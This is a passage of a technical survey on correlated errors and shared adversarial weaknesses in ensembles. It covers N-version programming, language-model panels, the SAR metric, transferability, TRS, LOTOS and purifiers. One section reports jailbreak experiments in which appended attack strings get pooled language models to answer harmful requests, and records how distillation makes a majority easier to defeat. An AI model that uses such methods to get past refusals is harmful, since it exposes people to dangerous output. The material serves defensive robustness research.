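independent members. Five members with ρ = 0.5 have an effective number of 5/3, or about 1.7, though the operator pays for five. A hundred would have an effective number of 1.98, and no ensemble with that correlation could exceed 1/ρ = 2.

The effective number is only a rough guide to how often a vote goes wrong, because it is based on the correlation between pairs of members, and a majority vote of five goes wrong only when at least three fail. The table compares four ensembles of five members, where each member fails 20% of the time.

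| How the members fail | ρ | Effective number | Majority fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 5 | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| Always in groups of three | 0.375 | 2 | 33.3% | never |
| All together on 8.6% of inputs, independently on the rest | 0.375 | 2 | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Always all together | 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |

The two middle rows have the same error rates and the same correlation between every pair, but the majority vote fails more than three times as often in one as in the other.

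### Where the doubt about independence began

Software engineers faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

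Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted, and was then run on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight of the 27 failed.

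Knight and Leveson had suspected this, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately. When the researchers asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing the critics of misdescribing their work.

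In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They kept the specification, the acceptance test and the million random cases, and varied the agent software, the underlying model and the programming language. The agents generated 69 versions, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. On 429 cases, at least two of these 48 failed together, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

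Voting still helped. A single version failed 387 times per million on average, while a vote of three failed 131 times per million. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. Under the same independence model that predicts 115 coincident failures, a vote of three would fail only about 0.3 times per million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate to about a third of a single version's, but that rate was still several hundred times higher than the model predicts. Correlated members can be worth having in an ensemble defence, but a safety argument that multiplies their failure rates is wrong by a large factor.

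### Panels of language models

Language models offer the best recent measurements of overlapping errors, because researchers can put the same questions to many of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on public leaderboards and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although no public information links the two. Models agreed more on wrong answers if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size, and so did more accurate models. The link with accuracy suggests that adding stronger models to an ensemble may not make its members' errors more independent.

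In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel's effective number was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A simulation that kept each model's error pattern at three levels of difficulty but made the votes independent predicted 94% accuracy for the majority vote. The actual majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single model was 71.8% accurate.

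An "error" in this experiment is a disagreement with the most common answer among 100 human annotators. Two thirds of the items came from the medium and high ranges of human disagreement, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the effect, though, because the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and it was 1.99 on a separate task with fixed correct answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

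Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was only 0.047 higher within families than across them, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relevant formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂:

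P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

One study measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A less correlated partner may not reduce shared errors if it also makes more mistakes. Jung and Song's diversity score for pruned members also combines error rate and correlation. For two members with the same error rate p and correlation ρ, the score is (1 − p)(1 − ρ).

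Larger panels run into a floor. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, treat each vote as a hidden score on one side of a cut-off, where part of the score is common to all members. If a member's accuracy is a and the hidden scores have correlation r, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In their measurements on 28 models, r averaged about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families (it is higher than the correlation between the failures themselves). For members that are right 80% of the time, the formula then gives an error rate of about 14%, down from 20% for one member. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the same floor for the best possible rule that sees only the members'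 answers. They also prove that picking the most accurate members is optimal if errors are independent. With correlated errors, a weaker model that fails elsewhere may add more.

Even this floor may be too optimistic, because the model behind it uses only correlations between pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine β, the share of questions that every member gets wrong. The two middle rows of the table above are a case of this, with β at 0% and 8.6%. In Chen's simplest model, a question defeats all m members together with probability π, and otherwise each member fails independently with probability q:

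β = π + (1 − π)qᵐ

Adding members shrinks the second term but does not change π. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about 2.5 times the 2.1% predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. With only 17 such problems, this ratio is uncertain, and Chen puts it between 1.7 and 3.4. The ratio was close to 1 for pairs of models and grew with group size, as the formula implies.

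No vote, cascade or random choice among members can be right more often than 1 − β, because each returns an answer that some member gave. Averaging probabilities can occasionally exceed this limit, since a class that every member ranks second may have the highest average. The limit also depends on the question format, because lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures. When 79 science questions had multiple-choice options, at least one model got each of them right, but without the options, every model failed on ten of them.

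A majority vote often scores well below the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

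Majority voting beat eleven of the fifteen models in Manrique and colleagues' study, so their conclusion that it does not help because the models fail together is too strong. The models scored between 57.7% and 90.5%, with an average of 74.6%, and the vote beat that average by almost ten points. It lost to the best model partly because weak and strong models' votes counted equally. Still, fifteen independent models with that average would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time, so the overlap in failures considerably reduced the vote's accuracy. Some of the overlap came from the test itself, which included questions about a document that the models had not received.

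Chen's results separate the effect of unequal accuracy among members from the effect of correlated errors. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, the vote averaged 10 percentage points below the group's best member on a hard set of questions. When Chen matched the members for accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated samples. Low correlation therefore helps, provided that the operator doesn't use weaker members to achieve it.

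A combination rule that uses more than the votes can recover some of the correct answers that majority voting loses. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had another model compare the agents' written reasoning at the points where it diverged. This raised accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points over majority voting. On school arithmetic problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, the method found the right answer 65% of the time.

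### An attacker chooses the input

All of these figures are averages over ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker searches for an input that works. For a majority vote of five, the failure rate on ordinary inputs is

P( at least three members fail on x )

and the failure rate under attack is

P( there is a δ within the budget such that at least three members fail on x + δ )

A type of joint failure that never occurs in a million ordinary photographs adds nothing to the first probability but can raise the second to 100%.

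A small example shows how this can happen with members whose ordinary errors are completely uncorrelated. Five members tell cats from dogs, and member m answers "cat" when the score

sₘ(x) = uₘ(x) + 100 · (t·x)

is positive. The first part, uₘ(x), depends on coarse features of the picture. For pictures of cats it is positive 80% of the time, it never exceeds 2, and it is independent from one member to the next. The second part is the same for all five. It compares the picture with a fine checkerboard pattern t, whose entries are +1/n and −1/n for a picture with n pixel values. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so assume for simplicity that t·x is exactly zero on ordinary photographs.

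On ordinary cat pictures, each of the five members fails on 20% of inputs, independently of the others. The correlation between their failures is 0, their effective number is 5, and the vote fails on 5.8% of inputs. An attacker then darkens every pixel where t is positive by 0.03 and brightens every pixel where t is negative by the same amount, which is within a budget of 8/255. This checkerboard pattern does not change the coarse features, but it lowers t·x by 0.03 and every score by 3. All five members then classify every cat picture as "dog".

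Real networks are more complicated, but they are also far more sensitive to some directions of change than to others. Ordinary images have such small components in the most sensitive directions that a test set is almost no help in telling whether the members share them.

Highly correlated errors also don't imply that one attack can fool every member. Five members might all fail on the same blurred photographs, while no single small change to a clear photograph fools more than one of them. Correlation measured on unattacked images therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve. Measuring it on attacked images is more informative, but the result depends on the attack. Examples made against each member separately may rarely fool the others, even when a joint attack would find a change that fools them all.

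### Counting the attacks that a pool of models needs

Every model in a group might have an adversarial example near the same picture, although no single altered picture fools them all. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, turn this into a measure by counting how many different altered inputs an attacker needs. Let a pool contain M models, and let C(x′) be the set of models that fail on the altered input x′. For a target share c of the pool, Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) is

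SAR = (1/M) · min{ |V| : |⋃ C(x′)| ≥ cM }

where V is any collection of altered inputs within the budget, and the union runs over the inputs in V. In words, it is the smallest number of altered inputs that together defeat at least a share c of the models, divided by the size of the pool. A model counts as defeated if it fails on any one of the inputs. If no collection reaches the target, SAR is 1 by definition.

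Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues illustrate the measure with a stylised pool of four language models. At first each model has its own weak region, so defeating all four takes four attacks and SAR is 1. As three of them train on the outputs of the fourth, the weak regions begin to overlap. Two attacks are then enough, and SAR falls to 0.5. Eventually one attack defeats all four, and SAR falls to 0.25.

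Finding the smallest collection is a version of the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard, so they use a greedy method:

1. Run a joint attack against all the models that are still undefeated.
2. Record the altered input if at least one of them fails on it, and remove every model that fails.
3. If the joint attack defeats none of them, attack one model by itself, and set that model aside if this fails too.
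4. Repeat until the defeated models reach the target share or none are left to attack.

For image classifiers, the joint attack is PGD on the average loss of the undefeated models, with 40 steps and three restarts.

The greedy choice can waste attacks. Suppose that one altered input defeats models A and B, another defeats C and D, and a third defeats B and C. The first two together defeat all four models. If the method happens to start with the third, it needs two more, one for A and one for D, and returns three instead of two. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues bound this waste. If k* is the true minimum, k̂ the number that the method finds and τ the number of models to defeat, then

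k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) · k*

where α is between 0 and 1. At every step, the joint attack must defeat at least a share α of the number of models that the best possible input would defeat. With 17 models to defeat and a perfect attack (α = 1), the estimate can be up to 3.8 times too high.

In practice nobody knows α. A weak attack may miss inputs that would defeat many models at once, and the bound doesn't limit that error. The estimate is therefore only an upper bound, like a measured robust accuracy. The average loss is also an imperfect target for the attack, because one badly fooled model can raise the average while the others still answer correctly.

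### What the image and language-model pools showed

The vision experiments use MNIST digits and three pools of 20 classifiers. The networks in the least diverse pool share a simple architecture and training data, and differ only in their starting weights. The middle pool also varies the training samples, image distortions and regularisation. The most diverse pool adds different architectures, mainly convolutional networks. At a budget of 0.05, the most diverse pool had a much higher SAR than the others, and its SAR stayed higher at larger budgets.

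Diversity may be only part of the reason. The most diverse pool was also the most accurate, at 99.2% compared with 98.0% and 98.3% for the others, and convolutional networks may be harder to fool at that budget. A model that no attack can fool raises SAR whether or not it resembles the other models in its pool.

A second experiment tested distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher). A ResNet-18 labelled 240,000 images of digits, and the 20 classifiers in the most diverse pool then trained further on those labels. The number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual models barely changed. This is the study's clearest evidence that a pool can become easier to attack as a group even if its members do not become individually weaker. However, the students had the same new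 images as well as the same teacher, so the images may have caused part of the drop.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested language models on 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse. The attack appends a short string to the request, and a model counts as defeated when a separate classifier labels its response harmful. One pool had six models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the other had eight models from five developers. The models in both pools trained first on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and then on reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table converts the reported SAR values into the average number of attack strings.

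| Models to defeat | Original pool | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6 of 6 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| 4 of 6 | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| All 8 of 8 | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| 5 of 8 | 2.72 | 1.90 | 1.80 |

The rows for four of six and five of eight apply to a majority vote. After both rounds of distillation, about one string per request was enough to defeat four of the six models, so a vote among those six on whether to comply would have offered little protection. The pool of eight was harder to defeat, requiring an average of 1.80 strings for a majority. If the attacker needs two separate strings, the vote still blocks the attack, because each request can carry only one and neither wins a majority alone.

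DeepSeek-R1 had little effect on the six models and a large effect on the eight, while Claude Opus 4.6 did the reverse, so neither teacher was consistently worse for the pools.

It is harder to say how much of the decline comes from shared weaknesses. Training on another model's reasoning can erode a student's tendency to refuse, and a student that complies with the unaltered request counts as defeated without any attack. If every model becomes easier to defeat, a given string will defeat more of them even if their weaknesses remain unrelated. In a pool of ten small models, SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0% and individual robustness by 5.3%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that SAR detects a risk that tests of individual models miss. That is plausible, but the two percentages measure different things, and a small loss of individual robustness could produce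 a larger fall in the number of attacks. A comparison with students that each had a different teacher would be a better test.

### Transfer rates compared with SAR

Researchers more often measure overlap with pairwise transfer rates, the share of adversarial examples made for model i that also fool model j. This takes only one attack per model and input, and it shows which models resemble each other.

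The average transfer rate does not show which models fail together. Suppose two pools each contain five models, A to E, with one adversarial example made for each model. In the first pool, each example made for A, B or C fools only those three models, and each example made for D or E fools only those two. In the second pool, A and B are so fragile that every example fools them, while C, D and E are each fooled only by their own. The average transfer rate between different models is 40% in both pools, but fooling every model takes two of these examples in the first pool and three in the second.

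Models can also share a vulnerability even when attacks rarely transfer between them. An attack on one model stops at a change that fools that model, which may be one of many. A different change within the budget could fool all the models, but only a search that includes all of them is likely to find it. SAR relies on such a search, so it covers this case, which pairwise transfer misses.

SAR also has limitations. A value of 1 can mean that every model needs a separate attack or that the attack never reached the target share, and these are very different results for a defender. The lowest value one attack can produce on a pool of M models is 1/M, so values from pools of different sizes are not directly comparable. SAR also assumes that the attacker can send different inputs to different models. This assumption fits a market in which many companies deploy related models, but not an ensemble,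 whose members all receive the same input.

Finally, SAR counts failures but ignores confidence, so at majority coverage it would miss a single overconfident member that swings an average. To test whether a particular ensemble resists attack, an operator has to run the joint attack through that ensemble's actual combination rule.

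## Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Separately trained members have different weights, but they usually learn from similar data, with similar methods and for the same purpose. Researchers have tried to explain their shared weaknesses by fragile patterns in the data, gradients that point the same way, and training methods that push models towards the same behaviour. These explanations overlap because models that rely on the same patterns tend to have similar gradients.

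### Fragile features in common data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace shared weaknesses to the data. A classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the label, including fragile patterns, called non-robust features, that a small change to the pixels reverses. Because these features are in the data, separate networks tend to learn the same ones. The checkerboard that fooled all five cat-and-dog classifiers in the invented example above is an extreme case.

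The researchers tested the idea by altering training images so that the labels matched only the fragile features one network had learned. They then trained other architectures on these images. The better an architecture scored on ordinary test images afterwards, the more often the first network's adversarial examples fooled normally trained models of that architecture. The explanation predicts this correlation, but a correlation across a few architectures could have other causes.

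*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) reports that adversarial examples transferred well between different models trained on the same dataset, but poorly between models trained on datasets with different distributions. A designer can't get the same reduction in transfer by splitting one dataset among the members, because each part still contains the same features. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST, and the networks still shared adversarial examples.

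Shared features should also put the models' class boundaries in similar places. According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the boundaries of two models are closer to each other, on average, than the inputs are to either boundary, even for adversarially trained models. A change that moves an image across one model's boundary therefore often needs to be only slightly larger to cross the other's.

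However, adversarial examples do not always transfer between models trained on the same data. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues construct a task that a linear model and a quadratic one (which also uses products of pairs of inputs) can both solve. Both models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, but the examples that fool one do not transfer to the other.

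*Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) summarises earlier work that found adversarial examples transfer more between models with similar architectures, lower capacity and high test accuracy. The link with accuracy is a problem for defenders, who want accurate members. It resembles the finding that more accurate language models agree more often on wrong answers.

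### What gradients can guarantee

Yang, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, worked out how much protection a difference between two models' gradients can give. They consider an attack that aims for a particular wrong class and may change the image by a total length of at most ε, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. The attack transfers if both models classify the original image correctly and both give the chosen wrong class for the altered one. Their upper bound is

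P(transfer) ≤ (r₁ + r₂) / (ℓ − εB·[1 + √((1 + s)/2)] − βε²)

where

- r₁ and r₂ are the two models' average losses on unaltered inputs
- ℓ is the smallest loss that either model has for the chosen wrong class on an unaltered input
- B is the greatest length of either model's gradient
- s is the greatest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles
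- β is the most that a gradient can change per unit of change in the input, so a smaller β means a smoother model

The square root is the cosine of θ/2, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. It appears because any direction the attacker picks is at least θ/2 away from one of them. For gradients at right angles it is 0.71, so an attacker who steps halfway between them still gets 71% of the full effect on each model. With five gradients at right angles to one another, an attacker can get 1/√5, or 45%, of the full effect on all five models at once. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues could fool several classifiers with a joint attack even though the classifiers' gradients were nearly at right angles.

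An example with invented numbers shows how the bound depends on the angle between the gradients and on their length. If the average losses add up to 0.4, with ℓ = 5, εB = 1 and βε² = 0.5, the bound on transfer is 16% when the gradients are parallel. Making them perpendicular lowers it only to 14%, while halving their length and keeping them parallel lowers it to 11%.

The βε² term is there because a gradient describes the loss only close to the image. If gradients change quickly, two models can have gradients at right angles at the image and still fail together a short distance away. Transfer also has a lower bound of the form C − k√(1 − s′), where s′ is the smallest similarity between the gradients, and C and k depend on the individual models and the attack. Both bounds rise as the gradients become more similar.

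These assumptions are demanding for a real network. B, s and β must hold for every possible input, which can't be checked by sampling images. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which make the gradient jump, so no finite β exists for them. The bound also requires a positive denominator. The theorem defines ℓ as a minimum over all inputs, which would include genuine pictures of the chosen class, where a good model's loss is close to zero, so the condition would fail. The theorem does not certify any actual ensemble and is best used as a guide to what a designer should reduce.

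The training penalty follows that guide. For each pair of members with loss gradients g₁ and g₂, it adds

λₐ · |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ_b · max over x̂ of ( ‖g₁(x̂)‖₂ + ‖g₂(x̂)‖₂ )

where x̂ is any point within a small distance of the training image, and λₐ and λ_b set the importance of the two terms. The first term pushes the gradients towards right angles. It uses the absolute value because minimising the cosine itself, as GAL does, would favour gradients that point in opposite directions, so that the members contradict each other. The second term uses PGD to find the nearby point where the gradients are longest and then shortens them there. Shorter gradients reduce B directly and are a practical substitute for controlling β. The full training objective is the members' average classification loss plus the average penalty over all pairs.

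Yang and colleagues also trained ensembles with parts of the penalty removed. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under full-knowledge attacks.

| Penalty | One-step attack, ε = 0.02 | 50-step PGD, ε = 0.01 | 50-step PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Angle, and gradient length at the image itself | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Full TRS penalty | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

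The ensemble with only the angle penalty did best against the one-step attack but failed completely against PGD, even at half the budget, which suggests gradient masking. Separating the gradients does little good by itself. The full penalty did much better, but these results don't show how much of the gain comes from less overlap between members and how much from members that are individually harder to fool.

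### Stronger members that are more alike

The second TRS term limits how quickly the loss can change, which is close to limiting a Lipschitz constant, the most an output can change per unit of change in the input. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) limited a network's Lipschitz constant by treating each layer as a matrix and reducing ("clipping") the matrix's largest stretching factor to a chosen value. As they lowered that value, individual ResNet-18 classifiers became more robust, but a larger share of the adversarial examples that fooled one ensemble member also fooled the others.

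They support the finding with an inequality. Let R₁ and R₂ be two models' average losses, x′ an adversarial example made for the first model, and K a Lipschitz constant that holds for both losses. Then

|R₁(x′) − R₂(x′)| ≤ 2Kε + |R₁(x) − R₂(x)|

The attack can move each loss by at most Kε, so a smaller K keeps the two losses closer together on attacked images. This does not prove that transfer increases, because if K were zero, the losses would never move and no attack would work on either model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore call the link between a smaller K and more transfer a conjecture, and support it with experiments.

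LOTOS and TRS conflict partly because they define transfer differently. TRS measures how often both models fail across all images, while LOTOS measures how often the second model fails on images where the attack has already fooled the first. Suppose an attack fools the first model on 90 of 100 images and the second on 45 of those 90. The LOTOS transfer rate is 50%, and both models fail on 45% of images. After clipping, the attack might fool the first model on only 40 images and the second on 30 of those. The LOTOS rate rises to 75%, but both models fail on only 30% of images. A higher LOTOS rate can therefore accompany a stronger ensemble, although each extra member then adds less.

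The remedy in LOTOS is to make the members sensitive to different directions of change. For each layer, let v be the input direction that the first member's matrix A stretches most, and w the direction that the second member's matrix B stretches most. The penalty for the pair is

max(0, ‖Aw‖ − m) + max(0, ‖Bv‖ − m)

It discourages each member from responding strongly to the other's most sensitive direction. With layers clipped to 1, the preferred setting of m = 0.8 still allows a response of up to 80% of the maximum. Lower values of m reduced transfer further but weakened the individual members. Replacing v and w with random directions left transfer close to the level achieved by clipping alone, so the choice of direction matters.

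The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against adversarial examples made on separately trained substitutes. The networks have no batch normalisation, a common type of layer that interferes with clipping. The first three columns average over ordinary and clipped substitutes, and the last two show results for each type separately, for ensembles of three.

| Training | 1 member | 3 members | 9 members | 3 members, ordinary substitute | 3 members, clipped substitute |
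|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Clipped to 1 | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% | 39.0% | 13.9% |
| Clipped, with LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% | 43.8% | 20.5% |

Clipping added about ten percentage points at every ensemble size, but going from one clipped member to nine added only 1.3 points, whereas going from three members to nine with the LOTOS penalty added 12.9. If the attacker also clips the substitute (last column), the clipped ensemble is no better than the ordinary one, and even the LOTOS ensemble loses more than half of its robust accuracy.

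The gains are smaller for standard networks with batch normalisation. An ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 classifiers had a robust accuracy of 30.3%, compared with 35.2% for a clipped one and 36.3% for a LOTOS one, so most of the paper's headline six-point improvement comes from clipping. LOTOS helped more when combined with TRS. Robust accuracy was 30.8% for TRS alone, 35.9% with clipping and 41.5% with LOTOS, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.4% to 92.7%. With adversarially trained members, the three figures were 60.1%, 60.9% and 61.7%, differences small enough to be within the variation between runs. All these tests used transferred examples, so they don't measure resistance to a joint attack on the ensemble.

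LOTOS adds little computation to clipping. Training three ResNet-18 members took 33.2 seconds per epoch with ordinary training, 74.9 with clipping and 79.3 with LOTOS, compared with 158.2 for TRS. The LOTOS penalty also reduced transfer when applied only to the first layer, so it can be used with members of different architectures.

The extra transfer of adversarial examples between models with small Lipschitz constants can be useful outside ensembles. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes a method for removing the influence of particular training data from a model. The method works better when adversarial examples transfer from the original model to one retrained without those data.

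### Training for the same kind of robustness

Adversarial training might align models in a similar way, by teaching them all to ignore fragile features and rely on the rest. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared which parts of a picture of an ostrich mattered to two versions of one network. The adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, and the ordinary version on feather texture and patches of background. Attacks on adversarially trained models alter features that many other models also use, which would explain why these attacks transfer well. Comparisons of individual pictures are only suggestive, though, because they do not show that changes to the head or legs fool the model the attack transfers to.

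In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) test more directly whether defences with the same aim fail together. If they do, an attacker who can beat one publicly available defence could also beat private ones of the same family. They study three families: adversarially trained classifiers, purifiers (which clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it), and vision-language models with adversarially trained image encoders.

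Their protocol allows only transfer attacks from a single substitute system, with no queries to the target. The main tests use a budget of 4/255 and count any wrong answer as a success. Many transfer studies allow 16/255, which can damage an image enough to confuse models that have no weakness in common. At 16/255, PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B (a transformer for images) fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50. The attack is plain PGD run through the whole substitute system, averaged over several runs if the system is random, so that a high transfer rate can't be explained by a clever attack.

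A robust target may resist transferred examples simply because it resists everything. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues define the normalised transfer rate

nTASR = (success rate of transferred examples on the target) / (success rate of a direct attack on the target)

If a direct attack fools the target on 20% of images and a transferred one on 10%, the normalised rate is 50%.

They also compute sensitivity maps to see whether defences remain vulnerable in the same places. A classifier's map gives each colour value of each pixel +1 or −1, according to the sign of its gradient, or 0 if the gradient is negligible. The similarity of two models is the average cosine similarity between their maps over 100 images. This similarity was close to zero between ordinary classifiers, and between ordinary and adversarially trained ones, but positive between every pair of adversarially trained classifiers.

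The table summarises the results at 4/255. The purifier averages exclude the undefended classifier, and the averages of normalised rates are calculated from the individual success rates in the study.

| Family | Direct attack | Transfer from an undefended model | Transfer within the family | Average normalised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four adversarially trained classifiers | 14.2–42.0% | 0.4% (ResNet-50 only) | 1.4–13.6%, average 5.8% | 18% |
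| Eight purifiers with one shared classifier | not reported | 5.0–32.8%, average 16.5% | 58.0–96.2%, average 79.5% | – |
| Three robust image encoders with one shared language model | 12.8–13.8% | 0.0–0.6%, average 0.2% | 6.0–11.8%, average 8.2% | 61% |

### Adversarially trained classifiers and image encoders

The results for classifiers support a shared weakness, but a modest one. PGD examples made on one adversarially trained classifier fooled another only 5.8% of the time, while examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary classifiers 2.8% of the time. The normalised rates differ more than these raw rates because adversarially trained targets are much harder to attack directly.

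Some of that normalised transfer may occur because the images on which one robust classifier can be fooled, presumably its least secure ones, are also insecure for other robust classifiers. Many different changes might then cause those classifiers to make errors. The low transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 to a robust one is evidence against this, since changes of the same size had almost no effect. But those changes are noisy, and noise has little effect on robust classifiers. A fairer control would use smooth changes of the same size that no attack had optimised for that image.

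Architecture is not the main cause here. The ordinary and robust ResNet-50 have the same architecture, yet transfer was only 0.4% in one direction and 5.6% in the other. Specialised transfer attacks did not help much. The strongest, OPS, was about five times as successful as PGD between ordinary classifiers (14.3% against 2.8%), but almost the same between robust ones (5.9% against 5.8%).

The vision-language models answered questions about images. They all used the same version of LLaVA, an open model, and differed only in their image encoder. Examples made with CLIP, the ordinary encoder, almost never fooled the systems with robust encoders. Examples transferred between two robust encoders, FARE and SimCLIP, worked nearly as well as direct attacks, with normalised rates of 86% and 91%. Rates involving the third robust encoder, TeCoA, were between 43% and 51%. FARE and SimCLIP both use adversarial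 training without labels, so their greater overlap is consistent with the idea that similar training goals produce similar weaknesses. However, the encoders also share an architecture and the systems share a language model, so the normalised rates are not directly comparable with those for the classifiers.

### Purifiers

The results for purifiers are much more serious. Wang and colleagues attacked eight purifiers, ranging from simple blurring and JPEG compression to diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then generate a clean version of it. They made the adversarial examples using a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model with three cleaning steps. These examples fooled all eight most of the time and took an average of 2.3 minutes per image to make. The average success rate against the eight purifiers was 79.5%. Wang and colleagues report 80.4% because they include the classifier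 with no purifier (87.6%).

The reported success rates appear to include some errors that the attack did not cause. The purifiers alone make the classifier misclassify an average of 7.3% of unaltered images. Subtracting all of these errors still leaves more than 70 percentage points.

A system that picks one of these purifiers at random for each image would therefore fail about 79.5% of the time. Voting would help little, because an average of 6.4 of the eight systems are wrong on each image. At least five must then be wrong on at least 58% of images, however the failures overlap. The vote could still be right on some of those images if the wrong answers were split among several classes.

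The shared classifier makes these figures harder to interpret. Every purifier passes its output to the same ordinary ResNet-50, which the attacker knows completely, so the attack needs to find a change that survives cleaning and fools that one network. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable, because attacks made through a simple blur succeeded 7.4% of the time against DiffPure, one of the diffusion purifiers, compared with 63.6% for attacks made through the diffusion substitute. This comparison shows that the choice of purifier matters, but not how much transfer would remain if each purifier had a different classifier. Transfer between ordinary classifiers was 2.8% at this budget, so using different classifiers could reduce transfer substantially.

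The sensitivity maps for purifiers are also weaker evidence than those for classifiers. To make them, the researchers add random noise to an image and label each location by how the purifier's output responds. A location gets 0 if the output barely changes, −1 if it always moves in the same direction whatever the noise, and +1 if it remains unstable. Every pair of purifiers had positive similarity, but two unrelated maps can also have positive similarity. If each map labels 80% of locations −1 and the rest +1, placed at random, their expected similarity is 0.36. A comparison with shuffled maps would show how much of the similarity reflects shared weak spots.

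### Ensembles that mix families

Combining members from different families, such as an adversarially trained classifier and a purifier with a separate classifier, might reduce shared weaknesses. Wang and colleagues did not test transfer between families, so their results don't show whether this would help. Their results suggest that eight purifiers in front of one classifier should not count as eight independent members. The same caution applies to students of a common teacher.

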